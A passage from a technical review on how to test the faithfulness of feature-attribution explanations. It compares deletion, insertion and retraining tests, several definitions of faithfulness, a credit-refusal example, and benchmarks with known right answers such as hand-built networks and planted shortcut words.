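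The rule had a larger effect on whether the test separated the methods from chance. With black replacement, the best method beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176, and HiResCAM beat it by 0.095. The black and white values were outside the range found in the test scans, so the network may have been reacting mainly to the strange patches. The study used only 116 test scans and one network, which classified 57% of them correctly.

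### Passing as a minimum requirement

A defender of deletion tests could argue that failing one proves an attribution unfaithful, even though passing doesn't prove it faithful. This avoids the circularity, because the test only has to rule out some wrong attributions, without identifying the right one.

The defender must then say what counts as passing. Beating a random ranking is a more reasonable requirement than getting the best score under every replacement rule, which leave-one-out and Marg would both fail to do in Ju and colleagues' experiment, as might every other method. But whether a method beats random also depends on the rule. HiResCAM fails to beat random when the tester uses black patches but does so comfortably with attention masking. Anyone who had tried only black patches would have rejected HiResCAM, probably because of a fault in the test.

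A faithful attribution can also fail the test because of how the model combines its features, as with the OR function. Failure is therefore stronger evidence against an attribution when the tester can show that another ranking would have passed under the same rule, for example by searching for the ranking with the best score.

### Optimising the score directly

Zhou and Shah propose using such a search as an attribution method. They ask why we shouldn't look for the explanation with the highest test score if that score measures an explanation's quality. Anyone who objects has to say what aspect of quality the score doesn't measure.

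They take comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the score. Trying every ranking of a 20-word sentence would take far too long, so they use a beam search:

1. Try each word in first place, and keep the 100 best choices (or all of them, if there are fewer).
2. Extend each of these partial rankings by every possible next word, and again keep the 100 best.
3. Continue until the rankings include all the words, then choose the one with the best score.

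They tested the search on film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how far each method gets from the random score toward the best score the search found.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Share of the way to the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0% |
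| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 30% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 65% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 67% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 80% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 90% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 100% |

The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME.

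Zhou and Shah checked whether the search was exploiting quirks of the score by trying its rankings on four other tests. The search came first on one, which counts how many words the tester must delete before the predicted class changes. It was also competitive on the two tests that leave-one-out is bound to win. A random ranking scored best on the fourth, which they attribute to a flaw in the test. But all four tests involve deleting words from the same classifier's input, so good results on them don't answer Ju and colleagues' objection.

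A check with planted evidence is more independent. Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels, altered the texts so that certain words revealed the labels, and trained new classifiers that could succeed only by using those words. When the clue was a single added word, the search always ranked it first, as did leave-one-out and LIME. When the clues were changes to common words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, 60% of the search's top-ranked words were of the relevant kinds, compared with 63% for LIME, 65% for SHAP, 40% for leave-one-out and 27% for a random ranking. The search therefore didn't have the clear lead on this check that it had on the deletion score.

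Zhou and Shah don't refute the charge of circularity. They extend it by pointing out that any attribution method can serve as a test. If d(x) is the attribution that the method gives for an input x, a tester can score any other attribution e by its distance from d(x):

$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert.$$

Method d will always score best on this test. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks, such as finding a misleading correlation that a model has learned. This would avoid the circularity, but it would measure usefulness instead of faithfulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

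Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to photographs and state their assumption that insertion and deletion curves measure something desirable. Searching through rankings of all the pixels in an image would be too slow, so they train a second network, Ra-NEM, to predict a good ranking. For each training image, they pick a random number k, keep the k pixels that Ra-NEM ranks highest, and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. They adjust Ra-NEM to raise the probability that the original classifier gives to the class it originally predicted.

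Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers on the insertion score minus the deletion score, compared with 0.422 for RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE came first. Møller and colleagues think this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking for a new image without checking it against the classifier's output. They also tested three methods under different replacement rules on one classifier, ConvNeXt, where higher scores are better.

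| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The order is the same in every column, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign that the ranking is stable. But they trained Ra-NEM with the same three kinds of replacement, noise, zeros and blur, so its lead doesn't show how it would do with a kind it wasn't trained on. An optimised map might also score well by triggering internal features that played no part in the original prediction.

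Even with a perfect optimiser and a fixed replacement rule, there may be no single best ranking. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking is best at every step of an insertion test if the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets. Suppose a model outputs 1 when features a and b are both present, 0.6 when c is present and at least one of a and b is missing, and 0 otherwise. The best single feature is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no ranking is best at every step. The best insertion score comes from adding c first, while the best deletion score comes from removing a or b first, because removing c from the full input doesn't change the output.

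## What an explanation should be faithful to

One ranking of the features can get the best insertion score while another gets the best deletion score for the same output. To say which ranking is more faithful, we need to define faithfulness. Researchers agree that a faithful explanation reflects what the model did, but they interpret "what the model did" in several ways, and the role of removal tests depends on the interpretation.

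### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers had tested faithfulness in practice and traced the tests to three assumptions:

- The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The Prediction Assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
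- The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest.

Stability tests rely on the Prediction Assumption, which Ju and colleagues challenged with their synonym experiment. Deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all rely on the Linearity Assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse this assumption, and the OR function violates it.

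If the assumption were true, removal tests would have an easy job. Suppose feature i always adds $w_i$ to the output, whatever else is present, and W is the sum over all features. For any set of features R,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=\sum_{i\in R}w_i,\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R)=W-\sum_{i\in R}w_i.$$

If features don't interact and both measures use the same replacement rule, a set with higher comprehensiveness always has lower sufficiency, so the two measures can't rank two sets in opposite orders. Opposite rankings under that rule therefore show that features interact in the model, but they don't show which set explains the output better.

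In the X-ray example, the original classifier is right about 90% of the images, and the retrained classifier, which learns to use the timestamp, is right about all of them. Their predictions differ, so under the Model Assumption their reasoning differs too, and the retrained classifier's accuracy is poor evidence about the original. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against tests that need correct labels from people, as retraining tests do, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

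Jacovi and Goldberg don't think any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find an input it gets wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

A deletion score such as a comprehensiveness of 0.44 doesn't mean that an explanation is 44% faithful, because the highest possible value depends on the model, the input and the replacement rule. The score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of a random ranking and of the best ranking found by a search, such as Zhou and Shah's beam search, but it still measures performance on only one particular test.

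### What readers take an explanation to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation can mislead people even when it meets the usual standard of faithfulness. They discuss two-stage models like the one Ju and colleagues built, and call the stages the selector and the predictor. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input.

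However, the selector might determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they took three existing designs and trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decisions from the selected positions alone. The classifier was more accurate than guessing in every case they report, though sometimes only barely. On one collection of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one model, where guessing would give 50%. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions.

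The words a selector highlights can also conceal the reason for a verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed by its length. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it predicts a negative verdict and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor receives only that highlighted word, but the system reached its verdict because of "Iran".

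Whether a removal test detects this depends on where the tester applies it. If the tester gives "disappointed" to the predictor alone, the verdict stays negative and the highlight gets an excellent sufficiency score. If the tester changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" and runs the whole system, the verdict becomes positive, which reveals the hidden reason. The example also weakens Ju and colleagues' stability experiment. They treated the selected words as the ones their model used, but their selector had read the whole sentence. When the selected words all change, the predictor receives different words, but the selector's reasons may have stayed the same.

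Jacovi and Goldberg therefore split the requirement in two. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what caused the decision. It is also aligned if the model behaves as the explanation leads people to expect. People might take highlighted words as a summary that was chosen before the decision and contains everything needed to make it, or as evidence that was chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text.

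Removal tests can check parts of these readings. Keeping only the highlighted words tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction, and changing the other words tests whether those also mattered. Neither test can show whether the model selected the highlighted words before or after it made its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg make a limited claim with their own method, predict-select-verify, and a test can confirm it. The predictor classifies the full text, the selector picks some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This check is a sufficiency test with a yes-or-no result.

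They also recommend explaining why the model chose one class rather than a particular alternative. In their example, a model classified a news story about faulty Siemens phones as technology when the correct answer was business. A search found that removing the headline changed the model's answer to business. Adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored the wrong answer. The result is useful because the removal is meant to explain a specific choice, technology over business.

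Jacovi and Goldberg say that researchers have no clear account of the part a heatmap plays in a decision, so it is hard to say what readers should expect from one. A reader could turn the scores into a highlight by choosing a cut-off, or take them as claims that one word mattered more than another. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that only an interpretation can be aligned, because the evidence it interprets has no meaning by itself. On this view, researchers must state how they interpret the scores before anyone can decide whether a deletion test is the right test.

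### Matching the steps inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculations inside a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for the explanations they produce. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also predicts the values inside the model, layer by layer, for the inputs in question.

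Two small networks show the difference. Each takes two inputs that are either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ. One calculates the left side of this equation and the other calculates the right side:

$$(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2.$$

The first network stores a difference and squares it, while the second stores a sum and a product. A description of the first network's steps would be behaviourally faithful to the second but not explanatorily faithful. A deletion test that replaces inputs with 0 or 1 gives identical results for both networks, as would any other test of their outputs on these inputs. The two networks reason in the same way under the Model Assumption, but not under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

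A feature attribution doesn't describe the intermediate steps, so this definition doesn't directly apply to it. A deletion test can still rule out some accounts of those steps. If masking a word changes the output, some path in the network must connect the word to the output. If the output stays the same, the model may not have used the word, or it may have switched to a substitute, like the model that uses x2 when x1 is masked.

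Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers have no known correct account of a network's steps to compare an explanation with. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, that a theory's successful predictions are a reason to think it is roughly true. If an explanation predicts the network's internal values at every layer, and changing those values has the expected effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. The argument is stronger when the explanation predicts more. An attribution that correctly orders a few drops in the output when features are removed predicts very little, because many different internal processes could produce the same order.

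This approach still uses removal, but inside the network. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria for saying that an internal pattern represents something is that removing the information harms the model's performance. They also say that the best explanation depends on the researcher's purpose and the precision it requires, so even a standard based on internal steps doesn't produce one explanation that suits everyone.

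### Predicting how the model will behave

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They developed this definition for the explanations that language models write about their own answers, but it could also cover attributions.

In their test, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a second, slightly different question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

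$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}}{1-\text{accuracy without explanation}}.$$

A value of 1 means the observer predicts every answer correctly with the explanation, and a negative value means the explanation makes the observer's predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. The explanations helped for every model, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, but about 5 to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved into the men when the sexes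 were swapped.

In that last comparison, changing one feature of the scenario exposed a false explanation, much as a deletion test might. But Mayne and colleagues object to some of the changes that such tests make. Random insertions and unrestricted edits can produce irrelevant or unrealistic questions, and changing one thing at a time can miss interactions. For six of their data sets, they therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features. On this definition, a deletion test matters only if the observer wants to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs.

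To apply the definition to the X-ray classifier, suppose that an observer without an explanation predicts its output correctly half the time (an invented baseline). An observer who knows that the classifier uses the shadow predicts every output correctly, so the NSG is 1. An observer who believes that it uses the timestamp is right 90% of the time, because the two features agree in 90% of the images, so the NSG is 0.8. The true attribution scores higher than the false one, unlike in the retraining test, but the false one still scores well.

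If the shadow and the timestamp agreed in every image, both attributions would have an NSG of 1. As with deletion, only an image where the two disagree could distinguish the attributions. The choice of related inputs therefore causes the same problem as the choice of replacement rule in a deletion test. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that any evaluation of this kind depends on which related inputs are chosen.

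An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model works. A list of the model's answers to nearby questions would have an NSG of 1. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly say that testing whether people can simulate a model may fail to detect a selector that hides its reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. The finding is good evidence that the explanations contained information about the particular model, but that information could be about its habits rather than its calculations.

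### Agreement with changes seen in training

The paper on Steerling-8B, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes. To the condition that training must have covered those changes (validity), it adds that the attribution must predict their effects to within a chosen tolerance (agreement). If $\Delta$ is the actual change in the output, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the scores predict and $\xi$ is the tolerance, then agreement means

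$$|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|\le\xi.$$

This is stricter than a deletion test, which uses only the order of the scores. In the film review, attribution A gave "tedious" a score of 0.70, but masking the word lowered the probability by 0.44. If the score is a prediction of that drop, it is wrong by 0.26. Attribution A put the right word first and did well on the deletion test, yet it would fail with a tolerance of 0.1. (The paper measures changes in the model's raw score for a word, before conversion to a probability, but the comparison works in the same way.)

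The paper's ideal input attribution is the leave-one-out score, measured with a mask token. It therefore defines a correct attribution by the same method that Ju and colleagues found built into deletion tests. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know what masking a word would do, and the circularity is then harmless because the scores are taken to measure only that effect.

Faithfulness still depends on which set of changes the explanation is meant to describe. The two zero scores that leave-one-out gives for the OR function are right about changing either input alone but wrong about changing both.

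The validity condition oddly implies that if a model was never trained on masked inputs, no attribution for it can be faithful with respect to masking, however well the attribution predicts the results of masking. It seems better to say, as Madsen and colleagues do, that the masking test is invalid for that model. The definition comes from a paper by Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, and it suits a model whose training included masks.

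Retraining on altered data satisfies the validity condition for the new model. But an attribution has to agree with the model it explains, and the attributions in a retraining test explain the old model. The tester would have to compute new attributions for the new model, and doing so would not test the original explanation.

### A requirement with details left open

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from treating faithfulness as a complete requirement when it is incomplete. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can judge an explanation's accuracy only if we know what it is supposed to mean. Highlighting a set of words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores could be meant to predict the size of each change, to rank the features, or only to identify the most important ones.

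They describe a faithfulness test by three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets against the original. The assessment is a rule for deciding which responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the results into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big],$$

where e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's output score. The tester draws comparisons ω from a distribution ν, assesses each with the rule ℓ, and combines the results by the method 𝒜. Either ν or ℓ must depend on the explanation.

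AOPC, for example, uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness but makes more comparisons, while insertion differs from comprehensiveness in both its comparisons and its assessment. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published criteria in this form and sort them into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | The scores predict the size of each change in output |
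| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls when replaced |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The output falls without the selected features |
| Dependence | AOPC | The output falls early as the tester removes features in order |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Disturbing the top features changes the output in either direction |
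| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | The selected features alone keep the output high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | The output rises early as the tester restores features in order |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturbing the other features changes little |

Tests can disagree because people have different concepts in mind, specify the same concept differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria disagree mainly because they specify the same concept differently. Their formulas reproduce each criterion's rankings exactly, so the criteria define different quantities, and more precise measurement would not make them agree.

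### Three measures, three winners

To show how far the criteria can diverge, they construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compare three attributions, labelled K, L and M here. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting these four drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

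| Attribution | Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| L | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| M | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

K exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own. But its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, so its sufficiency is poor. Removing those two features leaves an output of 6, whereas removing M's top two leaves only 1, so M has higher comprehensiveness. L has the best sufficiency because its top two features alone produce an output of 7, more than K's or M's top two.

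The three measures use different outputs of the same model, and none of their results is a measurement error. When features interact, the effects of removing them one at a time do not determine the model's output when two are missing or when only two remain.

Infidelity and comprehensiveness can disagree even when features don't interact. Suppose two features independently contribute 3 and 2 to the output. An attribution of 30 and 20 ranks them correctly but is ten times too large. An attribution of 2.4 and 2.6 is close to both true values but ranks them in the wrong order. The second attribution has much better infidelity and is the better choice for someone who needs to know the effect of a change. The first has better comprehensiveness if only the top-ranked feature is removed, and is the better choice for someone who needs to find the most influential feature.

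### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to credit decisions in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The rules are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve a future application.

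Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. They group related features into factors and pick an approved applicant's profile as a reference. They then use a Shapley method to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors, and name the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. The bank's procedure therefore contains a faithfulness test, and the lender can be asked to justify the choices in it.

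The setting helps determine which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference just good enough for approval. The official guidance lists a similar comparison as one acceptable method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each predictor.

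How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation (use of a large part of the available credit). Together, these raise the log-odds of default, the scale on which the method adds up effects, by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency independently raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries independently raise them by 2.5.

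The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2. A notice that lists two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

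The next table extends the example by scoring three possible notices in four ways. The first column adds up the Shapley shares of the two named factors, and the second adds up the effects of correcting each of them separately. The last two columns give comprehensiveness (the fall when both named factors change to their reference values) and sufficiency (the fall when the other two factors change to theirs).

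| Reasons in the notice | Shapley shares (higher is better) | Separate effects (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| History and utilisation | 4.0 | **8.0** | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5.0 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 6.5 |

Ranking factors by their separate effects counts the joint effect of 4 twice, so the notice lists both history and utilisation, although correcting the second adds nothing once the applicant has corrected the first. Comprehensiveness avoids this double counting and gives the highest score to the notice whose two corrections would help most together. But history and delinquency would score just as highly, so the notice might still omit the incorrect utilisation figure.

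Separate effects fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, so Shanklin and colleagues don't propose them as a general replacement for Shapley shares. They conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares has to explain why a factor's share of responsibility should decide whether the applicant hears about it. In this example, the goal of helping applicants correct their records is a reason against the Shapley notice, but it isn't a complete rule for choosing a different notice.

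The lender could retrain the model to decide whether to stop collecting utilisation figures, but the applicant would still be entitled to know whether utilisation counted against them in the model used to refuse the loan.

### How much of the agreement is built in

Shanklin and colleagues say that the eight criteria share a standard of accuracy, because each one checks a claim against the model's outputs. This common standard is partly a result of how they chose the criteria. Their framework includes a criterion only if its assessment uses nothing from the model except its output scores for the original and altered inputs, which excludes any criterion that examines the network's internal values or trains another model.

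They acknowledge this limit, setting ROAR aside because it intervenes on the model itself and restricting their conclusion to the kinds of test they cover. They also describe a possible deeper disagreement about faithfulness, in which one side would require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation and the other would require the output to fall when the explanation's features are removed. This disagreement already exists, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is close to the first position and deletion tests follow the second.

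Their separate argument that an explanation must make a definite claim before anyone can judge its accuracy is still convincing, but it applies more widely than they use it. You can't tell from a list of scores whether the features are necessary or sufficient, or whether the scores describe the model's outputs or its internal steps. The scores could even describe the data, as Haufe and colleagues' condition would require. The purpose of the explanation has to determine what the scores describe, too.

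For tests based on outputs, the framework's advice to report the three choices and the reasons for them is good and practical. Whether such a test is relevant depends on the broader choice of how to define faithfulness.

| What faithfulness requires | Role of a deletion test | Role of a retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting the model's reasoning, to some degree | Gives a graded result, which is easiest to interpret if features contribute independently | Relevant only if the new model reasons like the old one |
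| Describing the causes of a decision in the way readers will understand them | Can check whether features are necessary or sufficient, if readers take the scores to claim that | Does not test what caused the original decision |
| Matching the steps inside the model | Can rule out some accounts of the steps, but cannot separate models with the same outputs | Produces a new model whose steps may differ |
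| Helping an observer predict related outputs | Relevant if masked inputs are among those the observer cares about | Helps only to predict the new model |
| Predicting the effects of changes covered in training | A direct test, if it compares the sizes of effects and training included such masks | Makes the changes familiar to a new model, which needs its own attributions |
| Making an accurate claim about outputs, with details set by the purpose | One of several possible tests, whose three choices need reasons | Outside the framework |

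## How the tests score when the right answer is known

Definitions of faithfulness disagree most when features interact or can replace one another, but they mostly agree in simpler cases. If a classifier cannot respond to the background of a picture, an attribution that highlights the background is wrong. Although LIME and SHAP define importance differently, Zhou and colleagues say that either would give a bad explanation if it highlighted features the model ignores. A researcher who knows which features a model uses can therefore check a removal test directly, by ranking several attributions by how well they match those features and comparing that ranking with the one the test produces.

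Researchers have three main ways to establish the right answer. They can set a network's weights by hand, alter the training data so that only one feature allows high accuracy, or plant an artificial clue in ordinary data and confirm that the model has learned it.

Designing the data is not enough by itself, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show with a very small example. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had a circle in each place. The network learned to tell the images apart perfectly. It was still always right when it saw only the shapes near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when it saw only the central ones. Anyone who had assumed that it used both shapes would have marked down a correct attribution. (The check that exposed this was itself a removal experiment.)

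### A network with weights set by hand

The main network in *AttributionLab* identifies the most common colour in a picture, excluding the background. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The network detects each patch colour, counts its pixels and turns the counts into probabilities.

The colour detector uses only ReLU, a standard operation that changes negative numbers to zero. For a whole number x,

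$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. It follows that

$$I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

is 1 only when x equals N. For a pixel with the values r, g and b, the detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big).$$

This gives 1 if all three values match and 0 if even one doesn't.

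The right attribution follows from this design. Each pixel of the winning colour counts equally in favour of the verdict and gets 1, each pixel of another patch colour counts against it and gets −1, and background pixels get 0.

Zhang and colleagues then add an "Unseen Data Effect" to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on off-distribution inputs. Extra channels switch on at any pixel whose colour is neither a patch colour nor the background colour. Random connections link these channels to the part of the network that counts, so unfamiliar colours change the counts unpredictably.

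Painting a background pixel the exact dark grey of the background would change nothing. Testers commonly remove pixels by painting them black, which looks almost the same but switches on the extra channels and may change the output. If the output changes, the test credits a pixel that had no influence on the original output.

The same mistake makes some attribution methods fail. Zhang and colleagues scored attributions from 0 to 1, combining how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it finds. Integrated Gradients passed their threshold of 0.5 when its path started from the true background colour, but not when it started from black.

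### Removal tests on the hand-built network

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the right answer, then by insertion, by deletion and by Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N replaces N randomly chosen pixels, repeats this 100 times, and correlates the change in output with the total attribution score of the replaced pixels. The table gives the reported correlations between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the right answer.

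| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Unseen Data Effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unreliable when the network is given unfamiliar inputs. The figures seem consistent with this, especially for insertion, which starts from an all-black image and so contains the most unfamiliar pixels.

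But the two rows don't use the same right answer. The first compares the tests with a ranking based only on pixels of the winning colour, while the second uses the pixels of all four patches. This change moves one method, IBA, from second of the eight to last. The deletion test ranks the eight methods in the same order in both conditions, so its apparent improvement from 0.47 to 0.61 must come from the change in the right answer. The paper's appendix also describes the second row's network inconsistently, as free of the effect in the heading but still subject to it in the text.

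The correlations don't follow from the printed rankings either. Recalculating them with the standard formula gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the effect, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it. The correlations are still higher without the effect, but this improvement remains confounded with the change in the right answer. The experiment shows how an unfamiliar replacement colour can mislead a test, since the network was built to react to such colours, but it doesn't establish how much this harms the rankings.

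The tests did much better on a simpler network in the same paper. This network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after division by 30. The tests removed pixels by turning them black, the true background color. Across eleven attributions, including a random one and a constant one, the correlations with the right answer were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N.

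These results were close to guaranteed, because Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests to the network. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so comparing the new output with the original could make those pixels look useless. They instead compared the output before and after each single removal, and took any change to mean that the pixel mattered. In this network, that amounts to counting the white pixels, which are the right answer. The high correlations show that a removal test can work when the tester knows both the correct replacement value and how the model combines its features.

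### Data with only one useful feature

Zhou and colleagues alter the data and use ordinary networks and training. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a network using only the original features cannot have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. They then visibly change each input in a way that depends on its new label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that exceeds the limit by more than chance can explain must be using that change. When r is 0.5, the new labels are unrelated to the original features, so only the change helps predict them.

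The right answer has to include places where a change could have appeared but didn't. For example, if only positive images have a watermark in a corner, a network can recognise a negative image because that corner is empty.

Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds from watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue added to the images. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and nearly all of their attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods, putting 69% there on average, but the region covered 40% of the image.

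In another experiment, on beer reviews, every article became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

The right answer is less definite when r is above 0.5, because the original features are also useful. At r = 0.8, for example, a Shapley calculation for a near-perfect classifier gives only a lower bound of 70% for the change's share of the credit.

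These are all failures of attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues didn't apply removal tests to the same attributions, so we can't tell from their results whether the tests would have caught them. Zhou and Shah's later check with planted words comes closer to answering that, and it suggests that attributions with higher deletion scores don't always match the truth better.

### Planted words

A milder change leaves most of the data as it was. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial examples to three collections of text, making each collection 20% larger. In these examples, new made-up words determined the label in one of three ways:

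- One word gives the label by itself.
- One word gives the label only if a second word is also present.
- Two words give the label by the order in which they appear.

When a clue needed two words, they also put one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that word alone.

Two checks confirmed that the models had learned to use the planted words. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate on test texts whose labels depended only on those words. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

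The accuracy of each attribution method depended heavily on the model. For BERT, 87 to 100% of the words ranked highest by gradient size were planted ones, across all nine combinations of clue and data set. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored only 29 to 59%. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, multiplying the gradient by the input scored 100% whenever a single word gave the label, but as low as 35% when the clue needed two words. Gradient size found only about half of the planted words in most of the LSTM experiments.

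Bastings and colleagues didn't score removal tests either, but one of their results seems to conflict with Madsen and colleagues' masking test, in which Integrated Gradients scored well above the size of the gradient on the SST2 film reviews. When Bastings and colleagues planted words in reviews from the same collection, the size of the gradient found at least 99% of the planted words, while Integrated Gradients found 58 to 71% with the mask token as its starting point.

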